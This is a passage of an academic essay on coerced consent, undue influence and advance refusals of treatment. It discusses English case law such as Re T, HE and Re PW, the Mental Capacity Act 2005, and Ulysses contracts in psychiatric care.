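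Bajaj and Tomlin think the dispute arises because everyone treats consent as either fully valid or invalid. On their partial validity account, consent under severe third-party coercion weakens the recipient's duty without removing it. The doctor still has a reduced duty not to put the implant in the woman's arm. Sparing her a beating outweighs this reduced duty, though it would not have outweighed the full duty if she had refused. If her signature alone is enough to protect her, he doesn't need to insert the implant to spare her the beating, so that reason no longer outweighs his duty.

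They use this to criticise Dougherty's emphasis on sincere requests. Someone who answers "If you must" when a visitor asks to come in has validly consented, even though he makes it plain that he would rather she stayed out. They see no reason why consent under a third party's threat should require more enthusiasm. If the woman says yes but can't decide whether she would prefer the implant or the beating, the doctor has no sincere request. Dougherty's exception would then not apply, but Bajaj and Tomlin would still let the doctor proceed, because it is clearly in her interests. Dougherty's caution has some merit, since a doctor who decides for an undecided patient that an implant is better for her than a beating comes close to choosing in her place.

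The main objection to partial validity is that it takes some control away from the victim. The woman may want her consent to ensure that the doctor does her no wrong at all, and on this account it can't. Bajaj and Tomlin reply that she gains the option of permitting the act while insisting that it still wrongs her. They add that the best theory of consent need not give people as much control as possible over who wrongs them.

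Their account seems more plausible for the implant than for the teapot. A bystander who apologised for smashing the teapot would puzzle the woman who had just asked him to. A doctor who thought of the implant as ordinary contraception would have missed something important. But he may only need to feel regret about what the husband did through him, and Kiener argues that a victim can't justifiably resent a helper who did what she asked. The doctor doesn't have to settle whether he owes her an apology before deciding what to do.

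### Restraint and the threat of detention

Doctors sometimes tell a patient that they will detain her if she doesn't come into hospital voluntarily. Because they are both making the threat and receiving the consent, they can't rely on the exception for authorisation. Whether her consent is valid depends on whether they are entitled to make detention the consequence of her refusal.

*Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* (Dougherty 2020) describes a coach who threatens to drop a player from the team unless he takes a steroids test. The coach has the authority to do this, so the player's agreement is valid even if he believes that the coach is overstepping. A doctor who accurately tells a patient that she meets the legal conditions for detention may be in the coach's position. If she doesn't meet them, the doctor is threatening to lock her up unlawfully, and her agreement is invalid.

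Having the right to do something doesn't always give a person the right to bargain with it. Dougherty's earlier essay discusses a blackmailer who has a politician's racist emails. The blackmailer would do nothing wrong by publishing them, but he may not use them to extract a humiliating favour. Similarly, doctors who could lawfully detain a dangerous patient may not offer to let her go home if she joins their drug trial. Under the official code of practice for England's *Mental Health Act 1983*, staff must not use the threat of detention to coerce a patient into agreeing to admission or treatment, and any apparent consent they get this way is likely to be invalid.

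A similar problem arises when staff are holding a patient down and she says "all right". If they will let go only when she agrees, she may be agreeing just to make them stop. The law may allow them to treat her without her consent, but then they should record that they relied on their legal powers. If they write down that she consented, she may lose the review that a person treated by force would get.

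People in custody can sometimes consent. In *Freeman v Home Office* (1984), a prisoner serving a life sentence argued that he could not validly have agreed to drugs from a prison doctor, because of the power the doctor held over him. The English courts rejected this as a general rule. Such a rule would have stopped prisoners from consenting to any treatment by a prison doctor, including treatment they wanted. But the trial judge warned that apparent consent in a prison may not be real.

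Researchers have measured how much coercion patients feel, usually by interviewing them soon after admission about how much choice and control they had. Charles Lidz and colleagues (1995), in *Perceived Coercion in Mental Hospital Admission*, studied 157 patients. Those who reported threats or force felt more coerced, but those who reported persuasion did not. Patients felt much less coerced if they thought people had treated them fairly and listened to their side.

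For *Perceived coercion in voluntary hospital admission* (2014), Brian O'Donoghue and colleagues interviewed 161 patients in three hospitals. Of those who had come in voluntarily, 22% felt about as coerced as most of the involuntary patients did. People who had arrived under mental health legislation and then agreed to stay felt more coerced.

The 22% is not an estimate of how many voluntary patients gave invalid consent, because people can feel coerced by pressure that others are entitled to apply. In O'Donoghue's study, the voluntary patients who felt highly coerced tended to have more severe psychotic symptoms. Patients may also feel less coerced by an improper threat if the doctor is courteous and listens carefully before making it, though the threat is just as improper. Still, the interviews show that the word "voluntary" on an admission form is weak evidence that nobody forced the patient's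 answer.

### Undue influence

Some pressure involves no penalty. A relative can wear a tired person down until she says whatever will end the conversation. Dougherty's principles don't cover this, since he deliberately leaves out pressure that overwhelms people without changing their options.

The leading English case is *Re T* (1992). T was 20 years old and 34 weeks pregnant when she went into hospital after a car accident. Her mother was a devout Jehovah's Witness, but T was not a member of the faith. After some time alone with her mother, T unexpectedly told staff that she didn't want a blood transfusion. After another period alone with her mother, she repeated this and signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her. Staff had also told her that there were alternatives to blood. Her baby was stillborn and she became critically ill. Her father and her boyfriend went to court, and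 the Court of Appeal held that the doctors could lawfully give her blood.

Lord Donaldson, the senior judge, accepted that patients may take advice and give way to strong persuasion. The test was whether T had still decided for herself, or was speaking only for a quiet life or to satisfy someone else. He told doctors to consider the patient's strength of will, which pain, tiredness and drugs can weaken, and her relationship with the persuader. A parent or spouse can overpower a patient's will more easily than a stranger, particularly with arguments based on religion.

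This test is sensible, but people tend to apply it only to refusals, as they do with capacity. T's father and boyfriend also had strong views, and doctors often press patients to accept treatment. An assessor can guard against pressure from any side by asking what the patient said before a relative's visit and by talking to her alone afterwards.

English courts can also protect people who have capacity but live with someone who intimidates them. In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), a council alleged that a man was bullying his elderly parents, including over the ownership of their house. The Court of Appeal confirmed that the High Court could step in, mainly to help such people decide freely. This power covers people whom the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* leaves out because it requires an impairment of the mind or brain.

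### When the acting party can't tell

Coercers often hide what they are doing, and their victims may be unsure what they face. Dougherty's later essay deals with both kinds of uncertainty. He defends the Subjective Principle, on which consent is invalid if a person gives it because she believes she would, or might, otherwise suffer an illegitimate penalty. This holds even if she is mistaken. A man who dances because someone is pointing a gun at him is equally coerced whether or not the gun is loaded.

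Fear can invalidate a person's consent even if the recipient did nothing to cause it. Leo emails his new flatmate Ally to ask if he can use her breadmaker while she is away. She replies that she doesn't usually lend her things, but that her last flatmates bullied her for refusing a similar request, so he can have it. She then leaves for a retreat and can't answer messages. Leo has done nothing wrong, but Ally's consent isn't valid because she agreed out of fear.

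Dougherty admits that his principle is hard on recipients who act in good faith. If Ally had kept her reason to herself, Leo would not have known that anything was wrong. Dougherty answers that Leo would then be blameless but would still lack her valid consent. He compares Leo to a guest who leaves a party in someone else's jacket, which looks exactly like his own. The guest is blameless, but he still has to return the jacket at his own expense.

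Taken literally, the Subjective Principle also applies to the woman with the teapot, who asks only because she believes the bully will otherwise smash her vase. It therefore needs the same exception for sincere authorisation as the Complaint Principle does.

Whether consent is valid depends on what the person fears, so anyone acting for them who sees warning signs should try to find out what that is. Millum discusses researchers who invite a woman in rural Nigeria to join a study of high blood pressure. She says she has to ask her husband, and comes back the next day willing to take part. In one survey he cites, 47% of married women in a similar study there had asked their husbands' permission. Asking doesn't by itself show coercion, because some couples decide things together. The researchers need to learn how this couple decides and what she would want if nobody were pressing her.

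Asking questions can be dangerous if the husband finds out. Millum suggests giving the wife a way out that he won't notice. The researchers could tell him that she didn't meet the entry criteria. If he insists that she take part, they could give her the usual payment and a plaster for her arm without drawing any blood. Millum would enrol her only if they could find no alternative that she preferred and that would protect her.

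### Threats then and threats now

A threat invalidates only the choices it causes. If you decide to let your sister use your spare room, and someone then threatens you to keep you from changing your mind, she still has your consent as long as the threat made no difference to your decision. Anyone acting for a person therefore has to know when a threat began as well as what it was.

Suppose an old man signs an advance directive refusing life-prolonging treatment because his son has threatened to throw him out of the house. Two years later he is unconscious. The directive was invalid when he signed it, and it doesn't become valid just because time has passed and nobody is threatening him any more. The doctors should look to what he freely decided before the threat, or to his values. But if he told his own doctor, long after the son had moved abroad, that he was glad he had refused treatment,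 he made the choice again without the threat. The doctors can't tell from the signature whether he was coerced, and he can no longer explain it.

Pressure on a present wish is easier to investigate because the person can still talk. A woman freely agrees to heart surgery, but on the morning of the operation she calls to cancel because her brother is threatening her. The surgeon should not operate on the basis of her earlier consent, even though it would be natural to extend the Complaint Principle from giving consent to revoking it, so that the threat would make her cancellation invalid. She may sincerely prefer going without the operation to facing her brother, and postponing surgery is usually less serious than operating on someone who means to refuse. The surgeon should speak to her alone and find out whether she could have the operation without her brother knowing.

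Some people foresee the threat and leave instructions about it. A jeweller, for example, tells the firm guarding her vault never to open it on her orders if someone is threatening her. Months later she rings the guard, tells him a man is holding a gun to her head, and orders him to let the man's accomplice into the vault.

If the gunman will release her as soon as she gives the order to open the vault, the guard should keep it shut. Giving the order is enough to free her, so she doesn't want him to obey it, and her present wish agrees with her earlier instruction.

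If the gunman will shoot her unless the vault opens, she probably means what she is asking. On the Authorization Principle, the guard then has her valid consent to open it. He had promised her that he wouldn't, but she can release him from that promise. Still, her consent only permits him to open the vault. His contract would normally oblige him to obey her, but her earlier instruction excuses him from following orders given under threat. The remaining reason to open it, that doing so may save her life, is very strong.

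What he should do depends partly on why she gave the instruction. If she expected that fear would make her say things she didn't mean, the instruction applies only while he can't be sure she means an order, and no longer applies once he knows she does.

Alternatively, she may have wanted to make it pointless to threaten her. Suppose that without the instruction she has a 1% chance of a hold-up each year and a 2% chance of dying if one happens, so her yearly risk of death is 2 in 10,000. If robbers know that the guard will refuse, the chance of a hold-up might fall to 0.1%, while the chance of dying in one rises to 15%. Her yearly risk is then 1.5 in 10,000, so the instruction makes her safer overall. But if robbers haven't heard of it, they attack as often as before, and her risk is 15 in 10,000.

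An instruction like this works only if the guard will refuse even when she means her order. By the time she rings, the instruction has already failed to deter this gunman, and refusing can't change that. But a guard who opens the vault for that reason will open it every time a gunman makes her ring, and robbers will eventually learn this.

The guard should therefore refuse if he can't tell whether she means it, because she told him to refuse when in doubt. He should also refuse if opening the vault wouldn't save her. If he is confident that opening it would save her and that she means the request, he should open it, unless she had made it plain that she wanted him to refuse even if she would die. Even then, it is less clear whether her earlier instruction could bind him. Although she is frightened, her fear of a loaded gun is not a delusion, and she may understand her situation perfectly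 well.

People can get much of the protection with a more modest instruction. A woman with a contraceptive implant, whose husband wants her to get pregnant, could tell her doctor not to remove it until he has seen her alone, whatever she says in front of her husband. This commits the doctor only to a delay and a private conversation. If she tells him in private that her husband will beat her unless the implant comes out, and they can't find a safer option, the doctor may remove it.

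## Does the earlier choice still hold?

When a person can't decide now, or is answering under a threat, the acting party has to rely on what she decided earlier. The acting party then has to check whether she had the capacity and enough information to make that choice, whether it covers what is about to happen or was about a different operation, and whether she has since withdrawn it.

Parliament wrote these checks into sections 24 to 26 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. They apply to an "advance decision", in which an adult with capacity refuses a specified treatment for a time when she can no longer consent to it. A refusal that passes every check has the same force as a capable patient's refusal today, so doctors may not override it for her own good. Ruck Keene (2026), in *Advance Decisions*, mentions Brenda Grant, whom a hospital kept alive with artificial feeding for 22 months against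 her advance decision. The hospital trust paid her family £45,000 to settle the claim.

In these sections, calling an advance decision "valid" means only that the person hasn't undone it. A valid decision may still not apply to the treatment the doctors are proposing.

### Capacity and information

If the person lacked capacity when she signed, she never made an advance decision. In *A Local Authority v E* (2012), a highly intelligent 32-year-old woman with extremely severe anorexia had signed a refusal of any treatment to prolong her life. If she had capacity when she signed it, doctors could not force-feed her. The judge, Peter Jackson, said there should be clear evidence of her capacity at that time, and that it was not appropriate to uphold such a refusal if the evidence was doubtful.

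Ruck Keene compares a disputed advance decision to a disputed will. Whoever challenges the document has to raise a proper doubt, and only then must those relying on it show that the person had capacity when she made it. This looks like a reversal of the presumption that adults have capacity, but he points out that the Act states the presumption only in the present tense. The rule is reasonable, because nobody can go back and assess her, but it is easy to abuse. A doctor who dislikes a refusal can often find something worrying in old medical notes. Ruck Keene therefore advises anyone whose capacity might later be in question to have a professional confirm it at the time, though he knows that many people resent the idea.

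The content of an advance refusal can also count against it. In Mental Health Law Online's *NHS Trust v T* (2004), the court found that a patient lacked capacity, partly because of what her advance refusal of treatment said. Content is relevant if it reveals a false belief about the treatment. But an assessor's shock at the content shouldn't be enough to show incapacity, for the same reason that an unwise refusal today doesn't prove it.

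On Ruck Keene's account, a person can refuse treatment in advance without having been told about its benefits. An Australian judge reached the same conclusion in a 2009 case Ruck Keene cites, partly because people may refuse treatment on religious or moral grounds that medical facts wouldn't affect. Ruck Keene says the person must still understand what treatment she is refusing, in what circumstances, and what will happen without it, including that she may die. She must also understand that she can change her mind while she has capacity, and that after she loses it the refusal may bind her doctors even if she seems to want the treatment.

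Agreeing to surgery requires more information than refusing it, because a patient who agrees is giving up a protection. If she doesn't know what the surgeon will do, she hasn't released him from his duty not to cut her. A patient who refuses keeps the protection she already had, so her refusal counts even if she knows little about what she is refusing. This is more worrying when she wrote the refusal ten years before she fell ill. In *Re AK* (2001), a man with motor neurone disease asked doctors to switch off his ventilator once he had been unable to communicate for two weeks. The judge was more willing to uphold his instructions because they were recent and he knew exactly what would happen to him.

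The Act contains no separate check for undue influence, though Ruck Keene strongly suspects that a court would find some way not to enforce a refusal that somebody else had forced. But relatives who dislike a refusal might allege pressure in order to delay it. In *Re AB* (2025), a man's family believed that his living will was either a fraud or the product of undue influence. His fiancée said it was genuine. The men who had witnessed his signature said they had helped him with the wording, without any input from her. The judge, Nigel Poole, said that anyone who makes such a challenge must give reasonable grounds.

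### The treatment and the circumstances

An advance decision applies only to the treatment and circumstances that the person specified. It also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that something has happened that she did not anticipate and that would have affected her decision. Suppose a woman refuses all treatment for a cancer because she has watched her sister go through months of chemotherapy. If doctors can now treat the cancer with a daily tablet, they have good reason to doubt that she meant to refuse the tablet.

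Read broadly, this exception could leave the rule with little effect, because doctors could say of almost any contented patient with dementia that she had not anticipated how happy she would be. Ruck Keene notes that someone could make this argument, but thinks it comes very close to replacing the patient's autonomy with paternalism.

Refusals of life-sustaining treatment must also be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must include a statement that they apply even if life is at risk. A man known as D, frightened by an approaching operation, gave his sister-in-law a signed letter. In it he refused invasive treatment, including a feeding tube, if it would only prolong a life of much lower quality in a nursing home. Complications after the operation left him with severe, irreparable brain damage. His letter described his situation quite closely, but nobody had witnessed it, so it didn't count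 as an advance decision.

The witness rule makes forgery harder, but it also invalidates the sincere choices of people who don't know about it. The Act softens this by requiring whoever decides for the patient to consider her past wishes, particularly written ones. Ruck Keene observes that a letter that fails the formal test may still be strong enough evidence to settle what is best for her.

When doctors are unsure about a refusal, the Act makes treating legally safer than withholding treatment. A doctor who treats is liable only if he was satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal existed, and he may give life-sustaining treatment while a court decides. A doctor who withholds treatment must reasonably believe that there was such a refusal. This preference for treatment is defensible in an emergency, but it is a poor reason to leave the question open. In *Re AB*, Poole said that the hospital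 trust should have asked the court promptly.

### Why refusals bind and requests do not

Before she had a massive stroke, a woman known as AS wrote that she would want doctors to prolong her life "using any treatment including by artificial means". The judge quotes this statement, which was in line with her Muslim faith, in *Barking, Havering and Redbridge University Hospitals NHS Trust v AS & Anor* (National Archives). An equally clear and properly witnessed written refusal could have bound her doctors, but her request was only something for them to consider when deciding what was in her best interests.

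The difference exists mainly because a refusal only requires other people to leave someone alone, which they can always do, while a request requires their work and perhaps a hospital bed that someone else needs. A capable patient can't insist on treatment that her doctors consider futile or inappropriate, so it would be strange if she could insist on it by writing the request down a year earlier.

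This reasoning is less convincing when the treatment is available and doctors would give it to any capable patient who wanted it. A disabled woman may be less afraid of too much treatment than of doctors who think her life isn't worth saving. The law lets people bind doctors in advance by refusing treatment, but not by requesting it. Doctors should at least need a strong reason to go against a request like hers.

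An advance agreement, such as a patient's consent on Monday to an operation on Tuesday, permits the surgeon to operate but does not oblige him to.

### Consent and promises

If you promise to lend your neighbour your car on Saturday, he gains a claim to it, and only he can release you from the promise. If you just tell him he may take it, you can change your mind on Friday. Promises let other people plan around us, while consent lets them use what is ours and leaves us in control of it. We would have much less control if we couldn't withdraw our consent.

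People can consent and promise at the same time. A woman who has promised her brother a kidney may wrong him by backing out on the morning of the operation. But the surgeon can't take the kidney, because her promise didn't give anyone a right to cut her open against her will.

In *HE v Hospital NHS Trust and Another* (2003), the judge, James Munby, applied similar reasoning to advance refusals. He called an irrevocable advance directive "a contradiction in terms", and compared signing one to selling oneself into slavery. The comparison goes too far, because a directive may cover only one treatment, while a slave gives up control over almost everything. But he was right that it is odd for a directive to take away a person's control over her own body when its authority comes from that control.

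Section 24 lets people withdraw an advance decision at any time while they have capacity, and they needn't do it in writing. Under section 25 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the decision stops being valid if the person:

- has withdrawn it while she had capacity;
- has later given an attorney authority over the same treatment; or
- has done anything else "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision.

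The last clause covers people who change their minds without thinking of the paperwork. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* illustrate it with a former Jehovah's Witness, and the most important cases also involve Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds.

### Two refusals of blood

The patient in *HE* had signed a detailed refusal of blood about two years before she needed a transfusion to save her life. Her father asked the court to let the hospital give her blood. There was evidence that she had given up her faith when she became engaged to a Muslim. Munby ruled that doctors could lawfully give her the transfusion. He held that anyone relying on an advance refusal had to prove that it was still valid, and that any doubt should count in favour of preserving life.

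Heywood (2014), in *Revisiting Advance Decision Making under the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, asks what more the patient could have done, since her refusal was recent, thorough and witnessed, and she hadn't tried to withdraw it. He argues that anyone who wants to override such a document should have to prove that it no longer holds. His argument is persuasive, because otherwise a relative need only raise a doubt when the one person who could answer it is unconscious. The result in *HE* is easier to defend, because the patient there had refused blood as a Jehovah's Witness and had apparently stopped being one.

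The evidence in *Re PW* (Poole, 2021) was much more mixed. Mrs W was 80, had Alzheimer's disease and had been a Jehovah's Witness for most of her adult life. She had severe anaemia after bleeding from a stomach tumour, and another bleed could kill her at any moment. With a transfusion and treatment for the tumour, she might live another five to ten years. In 2001 she had signed a witnessed refusal of other people's blood "under any and all circumstances", even if her life was in danger.

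The judge heard the case by telephone between 11.45 pm and 3.25 am. He put the burden of proof on the hospital, as Heywood had wanted, and looked at what Mrs W had done since 2001:

- In 2020 she gave her four children power of attorney over her health. She knew that they were hostile to her religion, but she didn't tell them about the refusal or leave any instructions about blood.
- In 2021 she had a mistaken "do not resuscitate" notice removed from her medical notes, apparently without mentioning blood.
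- On the afternoon before the hearing, a geriatrician asked if she would have a transfusion to save her life. She said she would, if the blood was free from diseases. Half an hour later she told him that she wouldn't have one, that in that case she would die, and that she had made her peace with Jehovah.

Poole found that she had done things clearly inconsistent with the refusal and that it was no longer valid. He then held that a transfusion was in her best interests.

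Each piece of evidence has another explanation. Mrs W had not given her children power over decisions about life-sustaining treatment, as one would expect of someone who had already made those decisions. Poole answered that the 2001 document refused blood for any purpose, and that she had let her children decide about the less urgent uses of blood. But she may have forgotten the document, or been avoiding an argument with her family. And a Jehovah's Witness can want doctors to restart her heart and still refuse blood.

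The conversations are no clearer. The geriatrician thought Mrs W's first answer showed some thinking and her second was a set of stock phrases, but people often use stock phrases for what they believe most firmly. In his notes from that day, he tentatively concluded that she had capacity to refuse, and he changed his mind only on reflection. She had also refused blood when she spoke to the surgeon and to another geriatrician.

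Poole said that courts should not strain to find an inconsistency, and that a merely arguable one isn't enough. His ruling is hard to reconcile with that standard. His best argument is that the statute refers to a "fixed" decision, and that someone who gives opposite answers within half an hour doesn't have one. But many people with dementia contradict themselves, so if wavering is enough to cancel an advance refusal, the illness that brings the refusal into force will often cancel it too.

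In *Re QQ* (2016), another judge gave less weight to passing remarks. He said that a patient's fleeting statements that she would accept treatment wouldn't have invalidated her earlier refusal. This didn't affect the outcome, because he had found that she lacked capacity when she made the refusal.

### Conduct after capacity is lost

Mrs W presumably had capacity when she granted the power of attorney, but she lacked it when she spoke to the geriatrician. Poole held that both the grant and what she told the geriatrician counted. The clause on withdrawal requires capacity, as does appointing an attorney, but the clause on inconsistent conduct does not.

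Two years earlier, Christie (2019) had argued for the opposite reading in *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour*. Courts often interpret general words at the end of a list in the light of what comes before them, so in "eggs, milk, cream and other foodstuffs", "other foodstuffs" would include butter but not bread. The first two ways of undoing an advance decision both require capacity, so Christie argues that "anything else" should mean anything else done with capacity. Christie adds that Parliament wanted people to be able to plan for incapacity, which they can't do if anything they say after losing capacity can undo the plan.

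Her argument about the purpose of the Act is stronger than her argument about lists. Parliament wrote "at a time when he had capacity" into one clause and left it out of another a few lines later, and Poole's reading gives that difference some meaning. But that reading also makes the capacity requirement for withdrawal much less important. A woman with dementia can't withdraw her refusal, but she can make it invalid by saying clearly and repeatedly that she wants the treatment, and the effect is much the same.

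Christie acknowledges that her reading is harsh, because it would require doctors to let a patient die while the patient asked them to save her. Ruck Keene similarly describes staff withholding treatment from someone who is "begging" for it. Few doctors would do this, whatever the statute said, and a rule is bad if people will break it in the clearest cases.

Poole's reading is easier to accept because a patient whose later words invalidate her refusal isn't automatically treated. Someone must still decide what is in her best interests, and her earlier refusal counts in that decision. In *Briggs* (2016), another judge said that a court should also consider what it means to take away the self-determination the person tried to exercise.

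Christie imagines someone with dementia who refused life-saving cancer treatment in advance and now enjoys life in a care home. This enjoyment is hardly "clearly inconsistent" with the refusal, since the resident has expressed no view about the treatment. Whether the resident has revoked the refusal is a separate question from whether it should still have moral authority over someone who has changed so much.

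### Who should be able to revoke

Some laws let people revoke their advance directives only if they have capacity, and others let them do so whether or not they have it. California's Probate Code lets "a patient having capacity" revoke one. Section 166.042 of the Texas Health and Safety Code lets people revoke a directive "without regard to the declarant's mental state or competency", simply by saying that they revoke it. The Illinois Living Will Act has a similar rule.

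German law distinguishes a person's free will from her natural will. Free will requires the ability to understand a decision and act on that understanding. Natural will is whatever a person wants or resists, whether or not she has that ability. Under section 1814 of the Civil Code, a court may not appoint a legal guardian for an adult against her free will. Under section 1832, treating someone against her natural will counts as a compulsory medical measure. Her guardian may agree to it only under strict conditions, including that she would otherwise face serious harm and that the treatment follows any advance directive that applies. A court must also approve it.

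An objection by someone without capacity therefore has consequences in Germany, but doesn't automatically decide the matter. Under Section 1827, people may revoke an advance directive at any time and in any form. The section doesn't specify whether they need capacity to do so, and German lawyers disagree.

Sun thinks withdrawing consent should be easier than giving it, because Sun wants to protect people from unwanted contact. When Mrs W said that she would have blood after all, she was taking back a refusal, which removes that protection just as giving consent does. Sun's reasoning would therefore support a high standard for taking back a refusal rather than the Texan rule.

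The case for letting anyone revoke a living will has to rest on the consequences of each possible mistake. Living wills mostly refuse life-prolonging treatment. If doctors mistake a confused remark for a revocation, the patient lives on in a way she had rejected, and she or her family may still be able to correct this. If they ignore a real change of mind, she dies. But for a woman who believes that accepting blood is a grave sin, a mistaken transfusion is also a serious harm, and it can't be undone.

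Another weakness of letting any remark revoke a refusal is that the result depends on how often people ask. Suppose a patient with dementia who still firmly opposes a treatment gives the wrong answer one time in 20 because she is muddled. If staff ask her once a day, and her mistakes are independent, the chance that she will count as having revoked her refusal within two weeks is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Staff who want to treat her need only keep asking until she agrees, then record that answer. It would be safer to require the same answer to non-leading questions on several occasions, and to record every reply. In an emergency like Mrs W's, there may be no time for this.

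### When the person can no longer say stop

Munby noticed that an advance refusal becomes irrevocable in practice once the patient can't express any wishes. He thought it should stay in force, because only she could revoke it and she hadn't. In *R. v. J.A.*, the Canadian case about an unconscious woman, the majority drew the opposite conclusion from the Criminal Code, that her agreement ended when she could no longer ask her partner to stop.

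The dissenting judges, led by Morris Fish, pointed out that under this rule a man commits a crime if he kisses his sleeping wife, even if she had asked him to. The majority accepted that the rule might seem unrealistic in such mild cases but thought that Parliament had left no room for an exception.

Munby's conclusion and the Canadian one differ partly because they concern different kinds of choice. If an advance refusal still holds once the person can no longer withdraw it, other people must not touch her, but if an advance permission still holds, they may go on touching her when she can't object.

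But surgery under anaesthetic also relies on permission the patient can't withdraw. She has to be unconscious for most major operations, so requiring her to be able to say stop would deny her the treatment she wants. Stopping halfway could also injure her. Other staff are in the room and record what the surgeon does. When someone has agreed beforehand to sex while unconscious, there is usually no witness, and she may never find out if her partner goes beyond what she agreed to.

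These reasons for special caution about sex explain why a legislature might want a simple rule. Such a rule may protect more people from abuse, even though the dissenting judges were right that the woman had consented.

### How long preferences last

Lawyers presume that an earlier choice stands unless something suggests otherwise. That presumption is more reliable if people rarely change their minds, which researchers have tested by asking the same people about the same treatments more than once.

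*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), a review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues, found that in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of participants' preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill people were more consistent than older adults without serious illness, and preferences for going without treatment were generally more stable than preferences for receiving it.

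Peter Ditto and colleagues (2003) asked 332 older adults whether they would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine imagined illnesses, and asked again one and two years later. Preferences were moderately stable, and refusals again changed less than requests. People whose health had declined tended to want less treatment than before. This is some evidence against the worry that healthy people refuse treatment they will want once they are ill.

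A group's overall preferences can stay nearly the same even when many of its members change their minds. Marsha Wittink and colleagues (2008) surveyed 818 doctors, with an average age of 69, in 1999 and again in 2002. The share who wanted the most aggressive treatment barely changed, from 12% to 14%, but they weren't all the same doctors. The researchers concluded that asking again mattered most for people who wanted aggressive treatment or had no advance directive.

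If 30% of preferences change within a year or two, a doctor who follows an old document will sometimes be following a view the patient no longer holds. The figure probably overstates the problem for signed refusals, because some people answer questionnaires carelessly, and a person who signs a refusal before witnesses has usually thought harder about it. But these surveys covered only two or three years, and Mrs W's refusal was 20 years old.

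The obvious remedy, an expiry date, can end a refusal that the person never agreed to limit. This nearly happened in *X Primary Care Trust v XB* (2012), which Ruck Keene recounts. XB had motor neurone disease and could communicate only by moving his eyes. He used a form from the internet to refuse life-sustaining treatment from the point when he could no longer communicate. The form had a box marked "valid until", and a professional filled in a date without discussing it with him. When the case reached court on a Friday, XB seemed unable to communicate, and the date on the form was the following Wednesday. If that date had counted, he would have been conscious, with his refusal expired and no way of making another. On the Tuesday the judge ruled that XB had never agreed to a time limit.

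The Act sets no expiry date for a refusal, and its code of practice only advises people to review their decisions regularly. A doctor can detect a change of mind by asking about the refusal at each check-up and noting the answer. This does not cancel the refusal of someone who can no longer reply.

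## When the person asked in advance to be overruled

Most advance directives are written for a time when the person won't be able to say what they want, but a self-binding directive is written for a time when they will be refusing help. P, the man with bipolar disorder who wanted doctors to admit him as soon as an episode began, could use one to tell them to ignore his objections once he is manic.

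Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, asks how someone who has agreed to help a person against that person's later wishes should decide which side to take. Schelling, an economist, thought people often act as if two selves were taking turns in command. The choice is usually easy. If a man hands over his car keys at the start of a party and demands them back, drunk, at midnight, most of his friends will side with his sober self, to whom they will also have to explain themselves in the morning.

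Schelling takes a harder case from an old film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and the ship's blacksmith is coming to seal the stump with a red-hot iron. Ahab begs the crew not to burn him, but three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith does it. Ahab is lucid and knows what an unsealed wound will do to him. Until the iron touches him, he probably understands the stakes better than anyone watching. He also didn't ask the sailors beforehand to ignore him, so they have less evidence of consent than a doctor with a signed directive.

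At first Schelling thought the sailors were obviously right, but he came to doubt his judgment because he was thinking about Ahab's pain while feeling none himself, just as he thought about the problem of getting up in the morning only when he was already awake. He imagines that he and Ahab are about to be burned in separate rooms. Nobody who was ignoring Schelling's own pleas would ask him what to do with Ahab. He concludes that he can't weigh an hour of agony against the years of life it would save, and that he is simply taking sides when he backs the Ahab who wants to live.

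The people around the patient aren't impartial either. A wife who will have to help pay off the debts from a manic spending spree has her own reasons for wanting it to stop. And people are nearly always calm when they write directives, laws and philosophy papers, so the self that will object has no part in writing them.

Usually one self plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, which thinks only about the present. Schelling reports a suggestion by the philosopher Jon Elster that the planning self is the authentic one. This works well enough for smokers, but less well for a woman with anorexia who plans days ahead how to avoid eating.

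### With capacity or without it

Definitions of a Ulysses contract differ on whether the person must have lost capacity before others may overrule them. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* quotes two definitions. The philosopher Ryan Spellecy's covers treatment that people suspect they will not be "willing or able" to follow later, so it includes someone who can still decide but is unwilling to follow the treatment. Claire Henderson and colleagues define the contract as a request for care during a future period of incapacity, even if the person objects at the time.

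Directives that take effect only after capacity is lost are much easier to defend, because the person had capacity when making the earlier choice and lacks it when refusing now. The refusal still matters, because holding someone down is frightening and sometimes dangerous, but it doesn't cancel the directive as a capable person's change of mind would. Extreme pain may briefly have an effect similar to losing capacity. Dougherty thinks a surgeon may plausibly carry on if a patient who agreed to surgery without anaesthetic begs him to stop, because pain and fear have disturbed the patient's state of mind. Ahab's plea is harder to dismiss, since he makes it before the pain begins.

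If a directive takes effect only when the person loses capacity, it may miss the period when it would be most useful. *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) divides an episodic illness into remission, when the person is well; "spiralling", when warning signs appear; and relapse. Treatment during spiralling may prevent the relapse, but many spiralling patients can still pass a capacity test.

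They illustrate the cycle with Spellecy's story of Lucy, a professor of microbiology who has schizophrenia. After a long time without a relapse, she decides she no longer needs her medication and stops taking it. She becomes distrustful, then paranoid, and eventually disappears and lives on the streets until the police arrest her and take her to an emergency room. Medication makes her well enough to go back to work, and some time later she stops taking it again. Her doctors could wait until she has lost capacity, but by then she may already be sleeping rough. Acting when she first becomes distrustful may mean overriding a refusal she is able to make.

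Expecting to change one's mind isn't enough to justify a self-binding directive. Some writers have proposed Ulysses contracts for people who receive animal organs, so that they can't later withdraw from infection control. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* objects that these recipients don't expect a period of impaired decision-making. Protecting the public from a new virus might justify compulsory tests, but that justification doesn't depend on the recipient's consent. *Consent in flux* makes a related point about brain implants. Before the operation, a volunteer may agree to let researchers remove the device later, but then want to keep it after living with it. She now knows something she didn't know when she agreed, and nobody should presume she has become less able to decide.

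### Arguments for overriding a capable refusal

Dougherty describes a man, Alfred, who has wanted an earring for years. He arranges for a friend to pierce his ear, but on the morning of the appointment he loses his nerve and calls it off. The friend knows that Alfred always does this and that he will later say it would have been fine to go ahead. Still, the friend obviously may not pierce Alfred's ear. Anyone who wants doctors to override a capable patient's refusal has to explain why the same reasoning wouldn't justify the piercing.

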